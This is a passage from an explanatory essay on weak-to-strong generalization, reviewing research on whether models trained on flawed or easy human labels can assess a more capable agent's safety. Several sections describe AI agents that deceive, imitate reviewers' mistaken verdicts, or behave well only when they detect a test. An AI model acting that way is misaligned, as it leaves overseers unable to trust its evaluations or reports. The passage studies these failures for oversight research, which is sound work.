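Li and Cai prove that more unlabeled data does not solve this problem. They construct two imaginary worlds with the same questions, supervisor answers and student answers. In one, the student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 lower. Without ground-truth labels, any method for deciding whether the student beats its supervisor does no better than chance in at least one world. A limited number of correct labels can settle the question, but a developer assessing Agent N+1 has none.

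### Extending the result to yes-or-no questions

Most of the tasks in earlier sections have yes-or-no answers, for which models usually learn to output a probability instead of an arbitrary number. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) proves a similar inequality for these tasks, but under an unusual training method.

Standard training measures how badly the student's probabilities predict the supervisor's. The guarantee requires the reverse, a measure of how badly the supervisor's probabilities predict the student's. If the supervisor is 99 percent sure that an agent is safe and the student gives it a 50 percent chance, the standard measure is 0.92 bits and the reversed one is 2.33. The reversed measure therefore penalizes a student more heavily for being unsure where the supervisor is confident, which is a concern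 when the supervisor may be confidently wrong.

The set of answers that a single classifier can reach is also generally not convex. Mulgund and Pabbaraju get around this by training a weighted average of many output layers, and the remaining error term shrinks to zero as the number of layers grows. In their experiments, about 100 layers were enough for the gain to match the misfit closely. Ordinary fine-tuning does not guarantee a gain, and neither does their method if the student can predict the supervisor's probabilities exactly.

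### Wrong labels with correctly labeled neighbors

A student can also correct a wrong label if it treats similar examples alike and most of them have correct labels, because fitting the wrong label would mean getting the example's neighbors wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses this idea to bound the student's error. The bound assumes that the supervisor is wrong less than half the time within each class, that the wrongly labeled examples have enough correctly labeled neighbors, and that the student gives most examples the same answer as most of their neighbors.

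They tested the assumptions on film reviews with a crude supervisor. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The neighbors of a review were its paraphrases, which might not contain the misleading word. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained model's representation of each review. The table gives the student's worst result from five training runs.

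| Reviews that the rule labeled | Rule's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Truly positive | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student improved on the rule only for negative reviews, as the bound had guaranteed. Wrongly and correctly labeled examples were more strongly connected in that class than among positive reviews, where the bound guaranteed no improvement. The student also classified reviews that the rule had left unlabeled, with error rates of 16 percent on negative reviews and 29 percent on positive ones.

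Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counted words would learn nothing new. It could match all the labels by putting a large weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and ignoring every other word. This student would be a simple imitator of its supervisor because it can express the supervisor's rule directly.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) argues that students can correct their teachers' wrong labels when some training examples contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. For instance, an earlier agent might have told crude lies and also shown subtler signs of deception. Reviewers would label it deceptive because of the lies, and a model trained on that example could also learn the subtler signs. It might then recognize a deceptive agent that tells no crude lies.

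Human mistakes are probably less isolated than those of the film-review rule. Paraphrasing a review can remove a misleading word, but people who check reports and trust a long list of studies too much will trust it however the report is worded. When they mislabel a report, they would mostly mislabel similar reports too. A strong model that can recognize these cases can fit the wrong labels without making mistakes elsewhere.

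### Supervisors and students that rely on different features

A student may also avoid its supervisor's errors by using different information. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of identifying a car's brand from a picture. The supervisor looks at the car's complicated design, while the student looks at the logo. Mistakes about the design have little to do with the logo, so for the student they act like random noise and average out over many labels.

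Their analysis concerns variance, the part of the error caused by random noise in the labels that the supervisor learned from. Let *w* and *s* be the numbers of independent features that the supervisor and student use, and *o* the overlap between them. If the supervisor learned from *n* labels and then labeled *N* examples for the student, the variances are approximately proportional to:

supervisor: *w* / *n*

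student: *o* / *n* + (*s* / *N*) × (*w* − *o*) / *n*

Suppose the supervisor uses 100 features, the student uses 20, and they share 10, with *n* = 1,000 and *N* = 2,000. The supervisor's variance is then 0.1 and the student's is 0.0109, of which 0.01 comes from the shared features. If both used the same 100 features, the student's variance would also be 0.1.

Dong and colleagues assume that both models could do the task almost perfectly if their labels had no noise. This excludes the most worrying human errors. Reviewers who cannot tell a glass copy from the diamond would still fail however many ordinary cases they studied, so their error is not variance.

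*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) compares the main features of the two models' representations, without requiring the errors to come from noise. It shows that the student falls short of its strong ceiling because of errors that its own main features can express but the supervisor's main features do not cover. Errors outside the student's main features do not affect its answers to new questions, even if it has memorized every wrong label in its training data.

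Calculating the overlap between these two regions doesn't require task labels. In experiments with 150 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) and 52 large language models, the overlap closely tracked how well students did. A developer cannot calculate it for human supervisors, because that requires their internal representations as well as the model's. Patterns in human judgment could well be among a language model's main features.

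### Stopping before the student learns the errors

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) summarizes two explanations that depend on how a developer trains the student. Medvedev and colleagues (2025) show that a student can surpass its supervisor if training stops before the student has fully absorbed the supervisor's errors. Moniri and Hassani (2025) show that a student can compensate for a supervisor that had too little regularization, which usually penalizes large parameter values so that a model does not fit its data too closely.

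Early stopping works only if the student learns the truth before it learns the supervisor's errors, so it would probably do little for errors that are easy to predict, such as those on long questions in OpenAI's experiments. Stronger regularization helps with errors caused by the supervisor overfitting its own data, but a misconception shared by most experts may have a different cause.

In each of these accounts, the student has some advantage over its supervisor, such as better features or more careful training. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that a student can outperform its supervisor without such an advantage. In their setup, both are linear models of the same kind, trained by the same rule until they fit their data perfectly. The supervisor learns from noisy labels, and the student learns only from the supervisor's labels for *m* new examples.

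A student with *p* parameters cannot fully recover its supervisor's solution from *m* examples when *m* is smaller than *p*. With too few examples it misses too much of the true signal, and with too many it also learns the supervisor's noise, so it beats the supervisor only for values of *m* in between. Depending on the noise and the structure of the data, these values can form a single interval, two separate intervals, or the whole range below *p*. Once *m* reaches *p*, the student generally copies its supervisor exactly.

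In a second version, the student has more features than its supervisor. Whichever is scarcer, features or examples, determines how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out. A developer could limit the number of labels collected from human supervisors, and doing so fits the earlier calculation in which each extra label favors the imitator. But the theorem is about noise in the supervisor's training. A systematic error that affects many questions could survive the filter along with the truth, and finding the right number of labels without ground truth would require knowing a lot about the errors.

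### What pretraining has to supply

Somerstep and colleagues describe weak-to-strong generalization as the transfer of a latent concept that the student already has and the supervisor's labels help it find. Dong and colleagues note that this work emphasizes the limitations of plain fine-tuning. The latent-concept account assumes that the labels lead the student to the right concept, but flawed human labels may instead lead it to predict the reviewers' verdict.

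Two papers from 2026 analyze what pretraining contributes. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents the truth as a direction in a high-dimensional space, where the correct answer depends only on how far an input lies along that direction. In 10,000 dimensions, a random starting direction typically overlaps with the truth by only about 0.01. A student that starts there makes almost no progress on difficult concepts, even with correct labels, when the number of examples is proportional to the number of dimensions.

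Pretraining helps by finding a direction that stands out in unlabeled data. If this direction is close enough to the true one, training on the supervisor's labels can move the student closer still. The proof guarantees this only for starting points within roughly 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the true direction, depending on the type of model, but simulations succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees. In tests on hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models saved at different points in pretraining, weak-to-strong generalization appeared fairly abruptly once pretraining had progressed far enough.

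The supervisor's bias limits how far the student can improve. When the student is at distance *r* from the truth, the pull toward the truth is at least μ*r* − φ, where μ is the strength of the pull from correct labels and φ is the largest distortion the supervisor's errors can cause. The pull is therefore guaranteed only beyond a distance of φ/μ.

A student that reached the supervisor's direction would match every label, so training would not move it. If that direction lies within the region that the proof covers, the formula implies that φ/μ is at least as large as the supervisor's distance from the truth. The inequality alone therefore cannot show that the student ends up closer to the truth than its supervisor. A good starting point might already put the student closer, but pretraining on human text could also make a common human belief the direction that stands out.

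Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, begin with a student whose pretraining has identified only the small group of dimensions that contains the right feature, not the correct direction within it. They prove that the student can find this direction from a number of examples that depends on the size of the group, not on the total number of dimensions. For a group of size *s*, it takes roughly *s*^1.5 examples, or about 1,000 when *s* is 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

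The student also keeps its other skills, whereas standard fine-tuning in the same model can damage those that rely on similar features. But the supervisor's accuracy limits how accurately the student is guaranteed to find the right feature. Awano and Suzuki assume that the supervisor is almost aligned with the truth. If reviewers share a misconception about Agent N+1, this assumption fails, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the student to correct them.

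## Does training on easy problems carry over to hard ones?

Developers who distrust their reviewers' labels on hard questions can train a model only on questions the reviewers answer reliably, such as settled cases about older agents, and hope it applies the same standard to Agent N+1.

Clean labels on easy questions remove the advantage that a supervisor's errors give the imitator. But they don't favor the truthful reporter either, so the outcome still depends on which of the two the model was already more likely to become.

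### From third-grade science to college exams

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested how much worse a model does on hard questions when all its labels come from easy ones. They used seven measures of hardness. Six describe difficulty for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how badly smaller models predict the answer after training on varying amounts of data. The measures agreed only weakly, but models did worse on harder questions by every measure.

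The questions covered grade-school science, high-school and college science exams, general-knowledge trivia and arithmetic word problems. The researchers put eight or ten labeled examples in a prompt, or trained on 160 examples, and then calculated the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

The three scores are a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy labels, no labels and hard labels. If a model scores 50 percent with no labels, 58 with easy ones and 60 with hard ones, its SGR is 0.8. SGR's baseline is the model's own score before training, whereas PGR's is the weak supervisor's score. SGR therefore turns negative when labels make a model worse, a decline that PGR did not show in the chess experiments.

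With examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an SGR between 70 and 100 percent on all the human measures. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models did about as well on the exam questions. SGR fell as the gap in difficulty grew. On college questions, it was 74 percent with eighth-grade examples and 57 percent with third-grade ones.

Hase and colleagues think the easy labels draw out knowledge the model already has, perhaps by pointing it to a general representation of truth. To check whether the examples only showed the model what format to use, they tried trivial examples in the same format. These gave different results, so the content of the examples mattered too.

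They also compared training on easy labels with training on hard labels that were wrong twice as often, to simulate the many mistakes experts make on specialized questions. On some physics problems, people who have a PhD or are studying for one are wrong as often as 40 percent of the time. Once 10 percent of the high-school labels and 20 percent of the college labels were wrong, a probe trained on high-school questions did better on college questions than one trained on college questions.

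The simulation specified how often the labels were wrong but didn't model which questions a human expert would get wrong. If experts' errors on hard questions follow a pattern that a model can learn, the advantage of labels on easy questions could be larger in practice.

### A judge trained on easy mathematics

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, reasoned that because checking a solution is easier than producing one, a model trained to judge solutions to easy problems might generalize to hard problems better than a model trained to write them. They used competition mathematics problems rated from 1 to 5 in difficulty and counted levels 1 to 3 as easy. Their best reward models learned to judge both the individual steps of a solution and its final answer.

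In one test, a model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model's scores weighted each solution's vote on the answer. This beat a simple majority vote, especially on harder problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a model with 34 billion parameters solved 52.5 percent of the whole test set. Majority votes among 256 solutions, from models of the same size that had also learned only from easy problems, solved at most 46 percent.

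In another test, the reward model supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, including on hard questions where the researchers used no answers. The table shows accuracy for 7-billion-parameter models. PPO and DPO are two algorithms for training a model toward higher-scoring answers.

| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to easy problems only | 44.1% | 14.9% |
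| Solutions at all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% |
| Easy solutions, then DPO on easy questions | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Easy solutions, then DPO on all questions | 49.6% | 10.7% |
| Easy solutions, then PPO on all questions | 53.8% | 16.0% |

Sun and colleagues stress that their best runs beat training on solutions at all levels. But most of the gain from reinforcement learning came on easy problems. On hard ones the gain was 1.1 points, or about three of the roughly 270 hard problems in the test set, and with DPO, using the hard questions made the model worse. The researchers also decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on problems from all five levels, so the answers to some hard problems influenced the result. The voting experiment is better evidence that the judge itself carried over to hard problems.

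This test has since become too easy for models. In 2026 work that I describe below, a pretrained model with only 4 billion parameters solved 71.6 percent of the same 500 problems before any fine-tuning.

### Finer steps of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that the 2024 results were too optimistic. They measured how hard each question is for models, using the answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. They applied a formula from educational testing:

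probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The researchers estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the models' answers, on a scale where a model has a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73 percent chance if its ability is one point higher. They then sorted each benchmark's questions into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine.

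Models improved most on questions close in difficulty to the ones they had trained on. On a broad set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest group improved on neighboring groups, but did much worse from about the middle of the scale upward. When the gap in difficulty was large enough, fine-tuning sometimes made models less accurate. On one set of science questions, there was almost no gain in any direction. Training only on hard questions didn't reliably help on easy ones either.

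The two papers measure different things, so the newer one only partly overturns the older. Kordi and colleagues compared each model with its untrained self and had no equivalent of the hard-trained score in SGR. A small gain may therefore mean that no labels would have helped much, particularly since their models had already been trained to follow instructions. They also found that difficulty for models was nearly unrelated to most human measures of difficulty. Questions that are too hard for reviewers to label may therefore not be hard for models, though a question about Agent N+1 could be hard for both.

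Training on problems of mixed difficulty seems safer than training on a single difficulty level. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports experiments in which a student model learned from a teacher's feedback on the student's own answers. Students trained only on grade-school problems or only on extremely hard ones generally did worse than students trained on a varied set. A developer who has trustworthy labels only for easy problems can't make such a mixture.

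### More steps, or a different kind of judgment

A problem can be hard because it takes more steps or more knowledge, while the standard for a correct answer stays the same. For example, Agent N might have to check ten thousand lines of code for an honesty test instead of a hundred. A problem can also be hard because it calls for a different kind of judgment, such as deciding what those test results imply about an agent more capable than any the test has covered. Being good at checking code does not obviously help with that decision.

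In the experiments above, the hard problems required more steps or more knowledge than the easy ones. A long mathematical solution consists of steps much like those in a short one, which may be why a judge trained on easy problems remained useful on hard ones. College science requires more knowledge than third-grade science, but both have an answer key. Even the questions that Hase and colleagues classed as "evaluating", the most advanced type of thinking on their scale, were multiple-choice questions from school science.

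People also wrote the answer keys, so a high SGR does not show whether training on easy labels produced a model that reports the truth or one that imitates a competent examiner.

The most impressive recent transfer is also to longer tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained an open trillion-parameter model on 1,700 programming tasks graded by hidden tests. Its score rose on all six outside benchmarks, including from 31.0 to 43.4 percent on one that involves adding features to existing software. On a benchmark that involves building whole systems, it completed five of 20 tasks, up from one. Experts estimated that some of those tasks would take a person up to 400 hours, and no training task was comparable in length.

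Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks, and they ran each benchmark once. Their explanation is that the model already had most of the necessary knowledge and learned to finish work properly, for example by testing every requirement. Before training, its typical failed attempt on the new-features benchmark still passed 86 percent of the tests for the requested change. Every benchmark had automatic checks, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks where nobody can write such checks.

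### Would enough checkable tasks cover the rest?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects the gap between kinds of judgment to close as training broadens. In Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared reinforcement learning with the early history of pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalize well to other text. Models began to generalize well with GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the internet. Reinforcement learning has expanded from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks, and he expects generalization to follow as it did in pretraining.

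Patel objected that emphasizing checkable tasks suggests a lack of faith in generalization. Amodei answered, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." His remaining doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as a mission to Mars, a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. If progress falls short, he said, it will be because many skills carry over but "we don't fully get there".

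Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a small controlled test of this kind of transfer. They trained copies of one pretrained model with the same algorithm and number of prompts, and changed only the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies earned rewards for matching a reference answer, and others earned them from a reward model trained on human preferences. Another language model then judged their replies on two benchmarks of open-ended conversation, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The comparison also includes General-Reasoner, an existing model trained on 46 times as many prompts with checked answers.

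| Prompts and reward | Mathematics | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, checked answers | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| General-Reasoner | 77.0 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
| Conversation, preference reward | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Amodei's observation holds here, since training on mathematics alone made the model much better at conversation. Some of that gain probably came from learning to answer as an assistant, which the pretrained model did badly. But widening the range of subjects added only a few points, and General-Reasoner's much larger set of checkable questions added nothing further. When Yin and colleagues kept the questions from many subjects but replaced the answer checker with the preference reward, the AlpacaEval score rose from 35.1 to 47.8. These models had 4 billion parameters,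 and far larger ones with far more varied training may transfer more.

The table fits Bowkis and colleagues' reply to Amodei. They argue that models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but that people can judge writing, so developers can train on similar tasks with human feedback or with a model's criticism of its own work. This training explains the improvement better, in their view, than transfer from checkable tasks does. On a hard-to-supervise task, the reward that raised conversation scores in the last row would come from systematically wrong judgments.

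The LessWrong commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* takes a position in between, arguing that Amodei is mostly right about generalization, though models do less well on tasks unlike those in training. It also argues that more tasks are checkable than one might think, if being able to check their parts counts. Checking parts helps with the code and statistics in a safety assessment, but helps less with deciding how much they jointly prove about Agent N+1.

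The dispute is mainly about ability, but a model could become able to assess Agent N+1 without reporting its conclusions. Canavan and colleagues' tests with misleading features showed that even clean, easy labels may teach a model to track something other than the truth.

### Training proxies and true tasks

Bowkis and colleagues call the work that a developer wants done the true task, and a related task that is easier to train on the training proxy. In their honesty example, predicting the results of existing evaluations is the proxy, and designing a revealing experiment is the true task. Training on the proxy works only if three things are true:

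- A model that does well on the proxy also does well on the true task.
- This link still holds when the model moves from training to actual use.
- The model's performance itself holds up in actual use.

The runs by Yin and colleagues show that the link between a proxy and the true task can be weak from the start. Their eight reinforcement learning runs all scored between 77.6 and 81.0 percent on the mathematics problems, but between 29.9 and 61.2 on AlpacaEval. A developer who saw only the mathematics scores could not have picked out the model that was best at conversation. Likewise, an agent might predict the results of honesty evaluations well from superficial regularities, such as which company trained the model, and learn nothing about why models deceive.

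A link that holds in training can also break later. Suppose existing evaluations catch dishonest agents because those agents cannot tell a test from ordinary use. If Agent N+1 can tell the difference, it may behave well in every test. An agent trained on the proxy would correctly predict that Agent N+1 will pass, but that prediction would no longer be evidence that Agent N+1 is honest.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move from training to actual use than about the original link, because developers have promising ways to handle that move. One is online learning, in which the model keeps training on data from its actual use. This should help keep the agent's predictions accurate, since each new evaluation of Agent N+1 produces a result to learn from. But online learning would not reveal that the evaluations had stopped measuring honesty, because the new results would come from the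 same evaluations. To notice that, the developer would need an independent way to judge the true task.

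## Which training methods favor the student's own knowledge over its teacher's errors?

When easy problems are too unlike the real task, a developer has to train on flawed labels for that task. Plain fine-tuning rewards the student for matching every label, including the wrong ones. Several methods change the training objective or the choice of labels so that the student relies more on what it already knows.

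### Letting the student overrule a label

Burns and colleagues got their largest gains on language tasks from an auxiliary confidence loss, which scores the student on two things at once:

loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the weak label + α × mismatch with the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

"Mismatch" here means cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly a predicted probability fits an answer. The number α sets how much the student's own answer counts.

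Suppose the question is whether a model's reply was evasive. The teacher gives a 30 percent chance that it was, and the student gives 80 percent, which rounds to yes. The two parts of the loss have the same form, so together they pull the student toward a single blended target:

target = (1 − α) × 0.3 + α × 1

With α at 0, which is plain fine-tuning, the target is 0.3 and the student learns to abandon its answer. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65, so the student becomes less confident but still answers yes. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.825, and the student becomes slightly more confident than before.

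The researchers raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. If answers above 50 percent round to yes, the target never favors the teacher's answer over the student's when α is 0.5 or more, however sure the teacher is. In the example, the target starts to favor the student's answer once α passes about 0.29, which happens after roughly 8 percent of training for the largest students. From then on, the teacher can change the student's answer to this question only indirectly, through what the student learns from other questions.

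The loss therefore tends to preserve answers that the student reaches early, which helps because students in these experiments often answered correctly at first and adopted their supervisor's errors later. When the smallest supervisor taught the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80. The loss also reduced copying. When the gap between the models was large, stopping training at the ideal moment instead of the one suggested by the weak labels added about 15 points to PGR without the confidence loss, but only about 5 with it. On a few tasks, the student finally agreed with the ground truth more often than with its training labels.

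The loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for small students. It also helped little or hurt on some datasets where larger models do worse than smaller ones even when trained on correct answers.

Burns and colleagues set the method's rounding point so that exactly half of each batch of examples counted as yes, because they had balanced their datasets. This choice made little difference in most cases but a large one in a few. But nobody knows what share of a set of AI agents is dangerous. Burns and colleagues suggest estimating such shares from the weak labels, but if reviewers call too many agents safe, the estimated share of dangerous agents will be too low.

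### Smaller steps and more familiar text

On chess puzzles, PGR was high when the teacher and student were close in size but low when they were far apart. The researchers therefore tried bootstrapping, in which a small model teaches a slightly larger one. That model then labels new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on. They used two intermediate models before the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles for each step.

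Accuracy leveled off as students grew under direct training but kept rising with bootstrapping, which helped the largest students most. In preliminary tests, however, bootstrapping produced only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modeling, where a larger gap between the models had not lowered PGR even with direct training.

Bootstrapping is an old proposal in alignment in which people would align a model only slightly more capable than themselves, use it to align the next one, and so on. People would label data only for the first model, so their systematic errors would enter there. A later student can drop an error that is hard for it to reproduce, but nothing in the procedure removes an error that every model in the chain learns easily.

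Generative fine-tuning, the label-free training on conversation text described earlier, worked best for reward modeling. It draws on an older finding that a model trained to predict online reviews comes to represent their sentiment clearly. Burns and colleagues used all the replies, even those raters had ranked worst, and ignored the rankings, so the text should not have revealed people's preferences. When they also stopped training at the ideal moment, PGR reached 30 to 40 percent, about as good as on the other tasks, though finding that moment requires ground truth.

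They think the idea could work on other kinds of task but did not test it there. For safety assessments, the available text would be past assessments that people wrote. Predicting that text could make both the concept "this agent is dangerous" and the concept "this is what a reviewer would conclude" easier to find.

The researchers tried penalizing large parameter values, randomly switching off parts of the network, restricting how much fine-tuning could change each layer, averaging parameters over training, and using a loss designed for noisy labels. None of these standard remedies reliably beat plain fine-tuning. The researchers did not tune them carefully, however, and they point out that regularization may matter more for students that are better at fitting their teacher's errors, since the students they tested were rather bad at it.

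### Choosing which labels to use

Another way to limit the effect of the teacher's errors is to discard the labels most likely to be wrong, most simply by keeping only those the teacher is most confident in. Burns and colleagues kept the most confident 5 to 20 percent and found that this helped when the labels were about 60 percent accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70 to 80 percent.

*Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses the teacher's internal activations to choose which of its answers the student learns from. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi give the teacher, a weak model, questions with known answers and train a small network to predict, from the activations as the teacher finishes an answer, whether that answer is correct. They then use the network to score the teacher's answers on a new dataset and train the student only on the highest-scoring ones. The table gives test accuracy in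 three areas. For general knowledge and chess, the teacher has 0.6 billion parameters and the student has 14 billion. For mathematics, the teacher has 1.7 billion and the student has 8 billion.

| | General knowledge | Competition mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% | 4.3% | 6.9% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained on a sample of weak labels | 86.0% | 26.0% | 38.1% |
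| Trained on labels the teacher was sure of | 85.7% | 25.6% | 37.5% |
| Trained on labels the trust function chose | 87.1% | 26.6% | 44.1% |
| Trained on correct labels | 87.0% | 27.4% | 39.9% |

The researchers call the results "near-lossless". Like SGR, they measure recovery from the student's score before training rather than from the teacher's score. This is stricter for general knowledge, where the untrained student would already have a PGR of 0.78. But selection added only about one point on general knowledge and less than one in mathematics, because unselected weak labels already did nearly as well as correct ones.

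In chess, training only on the teacher labels that the trust function selected helped the student. About 95 percent of those labels were correct, and the student did better than one trained on correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles. The trust function favored easier puzzles, but that doesn't explain the result for this student, because random teacher labels with the same mix of difficulty brought it to only 35.9 percent accuracy. Replacing the teacher's moves with the dataset's official answers on the selected puzzles gave 43.6 percent, so most of the benefit came from which puzzles the student saw. With a different family of models, the method reached only 41.5 percent, compared with 54.5 percent for correct labels.

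Selecting labels also made bootstrapping work better. In a chain of models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the last student reached 48.2 percent with selection and 39.1 percent without it.

All of this requires correct labels. In chess they came from the same collection of puzzles, and in the other two areas from a different dataset with the same format. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved a trust function to a new format, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess, it became less reliable. Human reviewers are a harder problem because nobody can read their activations. A developer could train a model to predict reviewers' mistakes from records of past assessments, but it would learn from their mistakes about older agents and might miss new kinds of mistakes about Agent N+1.

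A developer may also have several teachers to choose from, and Li and Cai prove that the most accurate one can be the wrong choice. In the plane example from the theory section, where the truth is (3, 0) and the student can reach only the horizontal axis, a teacher with an error of 5 produced a student with an error of 1. Suppose a second teacher answers (1, 0), with an error of 4. Its student can reach that point, so it copies the whole error. The less accurate teacher is better here because its student cannot copy most of its error.

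The same reasoning applies to mixtures of teachers, where the weights that minimize the error of the combined labels can be arbitrarily worse for the student than the best weights. In a simulation, the correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34 when the errors were structured, compared with 0.70 when they pointed in no particular direction.

Unlabeled data cannot show which teacher is best, as the earlier section explained, but a small number of correct labels helps a lot. Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on how many teachers there are, not on how complicated the student is. With five teachers, answers between −1 and 1, and 400 correct labels, the expected loss from weighting the teachers imperfectly is at most 4/400, or 0.01. The proof covers students that learn by a linear rule, and the experiments use synthetic data. The result suggests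 that a developer with several groups of reviewers could use the few cases with known answers to find out which group's mistakes the model is least able to reproduce.

### Following a weak model's improvement

A weak model's answers reflect both what it learned in training and the limits of its size. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) try to transfer only what it learned. They compare the weak model before and after reinforcement learning and use the change to guide a stronger student.

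The student learns by reinforcement learning too, with rewards from a program that checks its answers. At each point in the student's answer, the method works out which next words the weak model came to favor during its own training, which gives a direction. It then splits the student's update into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it, and enlarges the first part by 50%.

Suppose the update is (3, 4) and the weak model's direction is (1, 0). The method changes the update to (4.5, 4). If the update is instead (−3, 4), the method changes it to (−4.5, 4), so it also speeds up changes that move the student away from the weak model. It phases in this second kind of speedup gradually, because a student's early answers are less reliable. If the checker's reward produces no update, the weak model adds nothing.

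The table gives average scores on three tasks, a mathematics competition and two kinds of logic puzzle. Each student's score is an average over five points in training, so both fast learning and a good final result raise it.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weak model | 44.0 |
| Student before training | 13.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with the checker only | 45.4 |
| Student matches the weak model's outputs | 45.7 |
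| Weak model's change only, first method | 37.8 |
| Weak model's change only, second method | 49.2 |
| Checker, with updates enlarged along the weak model's change | 60.8 |

The weak model doesn't have to be good at the task. On one set of logic puzzles, a weak model that solved 29 percent guided a student to solve about 88 percent.

For tasks that no one can check, a developer could still train the student to match the weak model's outputs, or to learn only from how the weak model changed during its own training. Matching the outputs left the student's average score only slightly above the weak model's, and one of the two methods that use only the change did worse than the weak model. Park and colleagues ran those two methods with their original settings, which may not have suited these tasks. All three methods also depend indirectly on an automatic checker, because the weak model improved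 by training with one.

### Nine agents look for a better method

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 research how to raise performance gap recovered (PGR). The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion.

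The three datasets consisted of yes-or-no questions. One asked which of two chat replies was better, one whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and one whether a program was correct. Each had one test set similar to the training data and one that differed, such as harder programming problems. The agents could not see the correct answers. They sent predictions to a separate service, which returned a PGR.

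For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat data: training on all weak labels, training on confident ones, unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. Their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, using about 800 agent-hours at a cost of roughly $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

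Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, and the agents shared code and findings. They did better when the researchers started each one on a different broad direction. When the agents chose for themselves, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the student train on its own predictions. A fixed workflow also held them back because it led them to run full experiments before they had used quick, small tests to check whether an idea made sense.

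The published examples of methods the agents found have PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. The best method combines two searches. One, described in the next section, looks for a "truth direction" inside the student without using labels. The other looks for parameters that make the student's choice between two replies independent of their order. Two other methods are easier to understand.

One method (PGR 0.78) corrects the weak labels with Bayes' rule. It estimates how likely each label is to be right and replaces the label with a probability.

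1. It asks the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings of the question and both orders of the replies. The average is the student's first opinion, and the spread shows how stable it is.
2. It estimates how often the teacher errs on each kind of example, based on the teacher's confidence, the student's opinion and its stability, and whether the two agree. This uses no correct answers. The method looks for the error rates that best account for the teacher's labels, given the student's opinions.
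3. It combines the student's opinion with the teacher's label. Suppose the student gives an 80 percent chance that reply A is better, and the teacher picks B. If the teacher picks B 60 percent of the time when B is better and 45 percent when A is, the chance that A is better falls only to 75 percent. If those figures are 95 and 5 percent, it falls to 17 percent.
4. It trains the student on these probabilities, uses the trained student's predictions to estimate the teacher's errors again, and repeats this once.

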